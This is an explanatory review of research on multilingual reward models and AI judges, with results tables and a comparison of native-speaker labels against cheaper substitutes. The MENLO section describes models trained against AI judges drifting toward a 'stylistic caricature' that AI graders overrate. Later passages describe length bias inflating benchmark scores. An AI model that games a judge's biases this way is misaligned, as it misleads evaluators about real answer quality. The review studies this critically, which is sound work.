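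Training Llama 4 Scout to copy the human grades raised its accuracy on pairs in Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters from 28 per cent to 94 per cent (29 of 31 pairs), a change too large to be chance. This variety accounts for nearly a third of Scout's overall gain from this training. Qwen3-4B stayed below 40 per cent on the same pairs. Perhaps the annotators of this variety applied a simple rule, such as marking down every answer in Arabic script, which the larger model could learn from the examples. Someone who reads Egyptian Arabic could check this in an afternoon.

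Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 test pairs per variety, or more than 17,000 in all. That is nearly three times as many as MENLO contains, including its training pairs.

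## Do better judges produce better models, and would cheaper signals have done as well?

Laboratories train judges to score another model's answers during training, and a judge that does well on a test may still do badly at this. Test pairs contain answers collected in advance, but training makes any kind of answer more frequent if it scores well, including kinds that the judge overrates. Meta and NVIDIA have trained models against the judges described above, and several academic groups have tried to get similar gains without native labels.

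### Training against MENLO's judge

Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The judge was a copy of the same model that had already learned from native speakers' ratings. The researchers left out localised factuality, which the judge had not learned to assess. For each of 3,000 MENLO prompts, the model generated eight answers. The judge graded the answers in pairs, from 1 to 5 each, and an answer's average grade became its reward. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more probable.

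Three AI judges compared the old and new models on 1,398 other prompts in all 47 language varieties. Native speakers compared the models in ten of those varieties: Arabic, German, American English, French, Hindi in both scripts, Brazilian Portuguese, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

| Grader | Varieties | New model preferred, % | Old model preferred, % | Average grade, old | Average grade, new | Gain |
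|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 10 | 69.7 | 9.6 | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 47 | 63.9 | 9.2 | 3.01 | 3.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5 | 21.9 | 3.44 | 4.29 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9 | 11.3 | 3.21 | 4.37 | 1.16 |

Native speakers preferred the new model by 20 points. The ten varieties have roughly 300 test prompts in total, so if the raters saw all of them, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

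On the same ten varieties, Scout's grades showed a gain more than twice as large. Scout and the native speakers gave the old model almost the same average, 3.36 and 3.31, but their averages for the new model were 0.55 apart. Almost all the disagreement was therefore about the new model's answers, as one would expect if training had pushed the model toward answers that AI judges overrate. Scout may share mistakes with the judge that supplied the rewards, since both were trained on the same ratings. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not trained on them and its grades showed the largest gain of all.

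Whitehouse and colleagues guess that AI judges favor a "stylistic caricature" of native quality. Suppose Brazilian annotators slightly preferred answers with a colloquial expression. A judge that learns this preference grades an answer higher if it has one such expression, and perhaps higher still if it has three. A model trained on those grades then learns to use three, which a Brazilian reader may find forced. The judge is unlikely to learn that three is too many if few answers in its training data overdid it.

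This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Longer answers could produce the same gap. The AI judges' grades showed the largest gain in tone (1.04 points), ahead of localised tone and fluency (0.89 each), so a caricature might exaggerate sympathy as much as local slang. Native speakers could check by marking the passages that sound overdone in each model's answers.

The experiment also does not show how much the native ratings contributed. Whitehouse and colleagues compare the new model only with its starting point, not with a model trained against a judge that had not been trained on the ratings. Training on the ratings raised the judge's preference accuracy by only about three points, so a judge without that training might have produced much of the same gain.

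### Training against NVIDIA's reward models

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B separately against three reward models: the one trained on multilingual labels, the one trained on HelpSteer3's English labels, and an older NVIDIA model. The reinforcement learning was much like MENLO's. Language models then graded the results on three English tests: MT Bench, with 80 two-part conversations; Arena Hard, with 500 demanding prompts from the Arena voting site; and WildBench, with 1,024 prompts from real users. The table shows these results next to each reward model's accuracy.

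| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench | Trained model: MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Multilingual labels | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| English labels | 79.9 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

All three runs improved the model on all three tests. Labels on Chinese, Korean and French answers therefore also helped with English answers. But more accurate reward models did not always produce better models. The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but led to the smallest improvement. The older reward model was the least accurate on both benchmarks, yet the model trained against it scored 11 points higher on Arena Hard than the one trained against the multilingual reward model.

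Length may be part of the reason. The older reward model did worse than chance on hard pairs, so it encourages long, formatted answers. If the language models that grade the tests also favour such answers, scores rise even when the content is no better. The multilingual reward model depended least on length, so its run would have gained least from this bias.

The prompts may matter as much as the labels. Each run used the prompts from its own reward model's training data. The multilingual run therefore trained on older prompts in 13 languages, with no programming and no English, but was tested in English on benchmarks that include a lot of programming. On WildBench, the run with English labels led the multilingual run by 7.3 points on programming prompts but by only 1.7 on data analysis. Repeating the runs with one shared set of prompts would separate the effect of the labels from that of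 the prompts.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the trained models with these three tests and no native speakers. The tests show which model writes English answers that an AI grader rates highly, but not whether the model's Korean or Polish improved, which is the main reason to collect labels in those languages. They would also miss any harm, such as answering Chinese prompts in English, which HelpSteer3's guidelines could encourage. The 17-point gap between the two runs is therefore weak evidence about what multilingual labels do for people who speak languages other than English.

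### Reward models that learned only from English

The simplest alternative to native labels is to train the reward model on English labels alone, which works only if the preferences carry over to other languages. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that found gains from such transfer in summarising and dialogue. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues found on translated test items.

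*CroCo* tests this substitute on two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. A translation model turned 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages, and each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt in every language. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained only on English preference labels scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. For example, if the scores averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the rejected answer was the one nearest to 2. Earlier research in English had found that models learn more from such an answer than from the very worst one.

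The researchers then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. The researchers argue that an English reward model should suffice to rank the answers, because DPO uses only their order, so it doesn't matter if the reward model scores a whole language too low.

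On EuroEval, a set of tests with fixed answers, the method improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, each trained alone or jointly). The largest gain was 3.6 points, in Italian, and the largest loss was 1.3. Training the models instead to imitate translated answers lowered their scores in nearly every case, by up to 11.3 points. These tests avoid the biases of AI graders, but they cover skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, and a model can improve on them without writing any better.

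Two AI judges compared each model's answers to open-ended prompts against those of its starting version, with a correction for length. A judge from the Qwen family preferred the new EuroLLM in all seven languages, 54 to 58 per cent of the time, and the new Tiny Aya 56 to 66 per cent of the time. Mistral's Magistral agreed on EuroLLM, by smaller margins, but not always on Tiny Aya. In Danish, it preferred the new Tiny Aya 49 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the Qwen judge.

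Magistral is less accurate than the Qwen judge on M-RewardBench (79 per cent against 91), which is a reason to trust it less. But the reward model that selected the training pairs is also built on a Qwen model, so the Qwen judge may favour the same kinds of answers. Ratings from Danish readers could settle the question, but *CroCo* includes no human evaluation and lists this among its limitations. All its languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results can't show whether an English reward model would rank answers in Thai or Amharic equally well.

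### Scoring answers with the model's own preferences

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, do without a separate reward model. They start with a version of Llama 3 8B that has already gone through DPO in English. DPO made some answers more probable than they were before, and the size of that change can serve as a score:

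score(x, y) = β × ln(P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)) − α × length of y

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after DPO. The constant β sets the scale, and α sets the penalty for length. If DPO made an answer three times as probable, the first term is β × 1.10.

The prompt x is always in English, the language in which the model learned its preferences. When the answer y should be in Spanish, for example, the prompt includes an instruction to answer in Spanish. For each of 3,000 prompts in each language, the model writes ten answers and the formula scores them. The best and worst answers become a preference pair for another round of DPO.

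After two rounds, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French rose from 13.7 to 26.4 per cent, with GPT-4 as the grader. Its answers also became a third longer. Correcting for length reduced the gain from 12.7 points to 6.0.

Gains varied widely among languages with less data. Thai rose from 14.2 to 29.6 per cent and Bengali from 4.4 to 14.1, but Swahili only from 3.4 to 6.3. The method selects among answers that the model can already write, which may explain why it does little for a model with poor Swahili.

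Yang and colleagues also compared ways of carrying English preferences into other languages. They checked how often each kind of score agreed with GPT-4o on 100 pairs of answers per language. On average over Spanish, Russian, German and French, the formula agreed on 65 per cent of pairs. Using the prompt in the target language instead of English reduced agreement to 56 per cent, and translating the answer into English before scoring it reduced agreement to 47 per cent, below chance. A reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena agreed on 62 per cent. With 400 pairs, the three-point gap between that model and the formula could easily be chance.

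GPT-4o decided what counted as right in that last comparison, so the result may not show that human votes add little. The win rates have the same problem, because GPT-4 supplied the English preference labels in UltraFeedback and then graded the final answers. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's preferences in English can carry over to a model's answers in Spanish and, to a lesser degree, Swahili. Native speakers did not rate the answers, and Yang and colleagues leave cultural differences to future work.

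In *CroCo*'s comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with implicit cross-lingual rewards scored 4 to 10 points below the unmodified EuroLLM-9B on EuroEval. The two models have different origins, so the gap is weak evidence about the method.

### Preference pairs from corrected translations

The corrected machine translations that CAPO uses as preference pairs cost nothing extra, because translators had already made the corrections for other purposes. Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 of these pairs, 100 from English into each of eight languages (Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese, German and Chinese). Their method drops the frozen copy of the model from the DPO formula and adds a term based on the ratio between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The size of each training update therefore depends on how clearly the model already separates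 the answers.

On a multilingual version of MT Bench, which GPT-4 Turbo graded from 1 to 10, the average over seven languages rose from 7.03 to 7.40. Ordinary DPO on the same 800 pairs reached only 7.09, so most of the gain depended on the new formula, not the corrections alone. Chinese improved most, from 6.55 to 7.62, while German fell from 7.43 to 7.07. Each language had only 80 test items, so shifts of a few tenths are hard to interpret.

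French, Spanish and Japanese had no training pairs but improved by 0.36 points on average, compared with 0.43 for German, Italian and Chinese, which had pairs. The model more likely learned something general from the translators' corrections than how to write well in a particular language, since language-specific lessons would be expected to give the covered languages a larger advantage.

GPT-4o also compared summaries of news articles, and in most languages it preferred the CAPO model's summaries to the starting model's. In Spanish the CAPO model won 64 per cent of the time, but with 50 summaries per language the margin of error is about 13 points. People supplied every training label in this study, but GPT models and automatic rules assessed the results.

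### A fluent model from a disfluent judge

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) did ask native speakers. They wanted a model that answers well in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, without any Norwegian instruction data. They started with NorMistral 11B, which had already been trained on a large amount of Norwegian text.

They first trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer users. In the main stage, the model wrote eight Norwegian answers to each machine-translated prompt, and an AI judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, graded them for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. They also gave the judge a good English answer to the prompt, but did not tell it to grade fluency. Training made the better-graded answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

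The judge writes poor Norwegian, but it only grades answers. The model learns only from sentences it wrote itself, drawing on Norwegian text it had already been trained on. A judge therefore only needs to understand Norwegian well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

For comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained the same starting model to imitate machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers compared pairs of texts for fluency and preferred the model trained with the judge to the one trained on translations in 67.5 per cent of comparisons between the two. They also found it more fluent than Mistral Nemo, which was the judge.

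*CroCo* also suggests that a model should be trained on its own answers. When EuroLLM was trained on pairs that Tiny Aya wrote, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and often disappeared.

The Norwegian speakers compared the models only for fluency, not for tone or knowledge of Norway. The result also depends on the pretrained model. Norwegian has only about 5 million speakers, but researchers had already built several models for it. Many languages with more speakers have no model that writes as well, and the method can't preserve fluency that the pretrained model lacks.

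### Should native speakers test models instead of training them?

Together these studies make a serious case that native speakers' time is better spent on testing models than on labeling training data. Training needs a signal that puts answers in the same language in roughly the right order, and English labels seem to provide one in many languages. A model can learn fluency from the text it is trained on. Testing needs native speakers because AI graders make errors that only people who speak the language can find. AI graders reported more than twice the gain that native speakers saw in MENLO, and two AI graders disagreed about whether a model's Danish had improved.

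Testing also takes fewer judgments than training. About 400 comparisons give a win rate with a margin of error of 5 points, and they would cost around $5,000 at the price in the earlier example. An organiser who can afford 400 Indonesian pairs, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 has, would learn more by using them to test a finished model than by adding them to a large English training set.

The opposing view is that tone, local knowledge and fluency don't transfer from English, and that the studies of substitutes could not have detected this. AI models graded the open-ended answers in all of these studies except the Norwegian one, and a model that can't tell when a Spanish answer sounds translated will not penalise it. In MENLO, training the judge on English ratings alone did not improve its judgments in other languages, but training it on ratings from all language varieties did.

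This reply is stronger for some qualities than for others, and it is weak on local facts, where native ratings did not clearly improve even MENLO's judge. For fluency, the Norwegian study shows that a model with good pretraining can write well without native labels. A model with poor pretraining would gain more from additional text in the language than from labels on its stiff sentences.

The case for native training labels is strongest for tone. Whether an answer to a grieving friend is warm enough in Thai depends on Thai readers, and a model may have read plenty of Thai without learning what to say as an assistant. MENLO's judge improved on localised tone after training on native ratings. But a model trained against that judge produced the caricature, which would also be a failure of tone if that is what the native speakers disliked.

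Researchers could largely settle the question by training the same model on the same prompts three times, once against a judge with native ratings, once against the same judge without them, and once against an English reward model. Native speakers would then compare the results without knowing which was which. Whitehouse and colleagues already have the prompts, judges and raters, so they would need only two extra runs and the comparisons.

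Labels collected to test a model can also help train the judge. When native speakers compare a new model with an old one, they label the kinds of answer that the judge may have overrated. An organiser can add some of these labels to the judge's training data before the next round of training and keep the rest for independent testing. But each new model needs fresh comparisons, whereas one set of training labels can serve many reward models.
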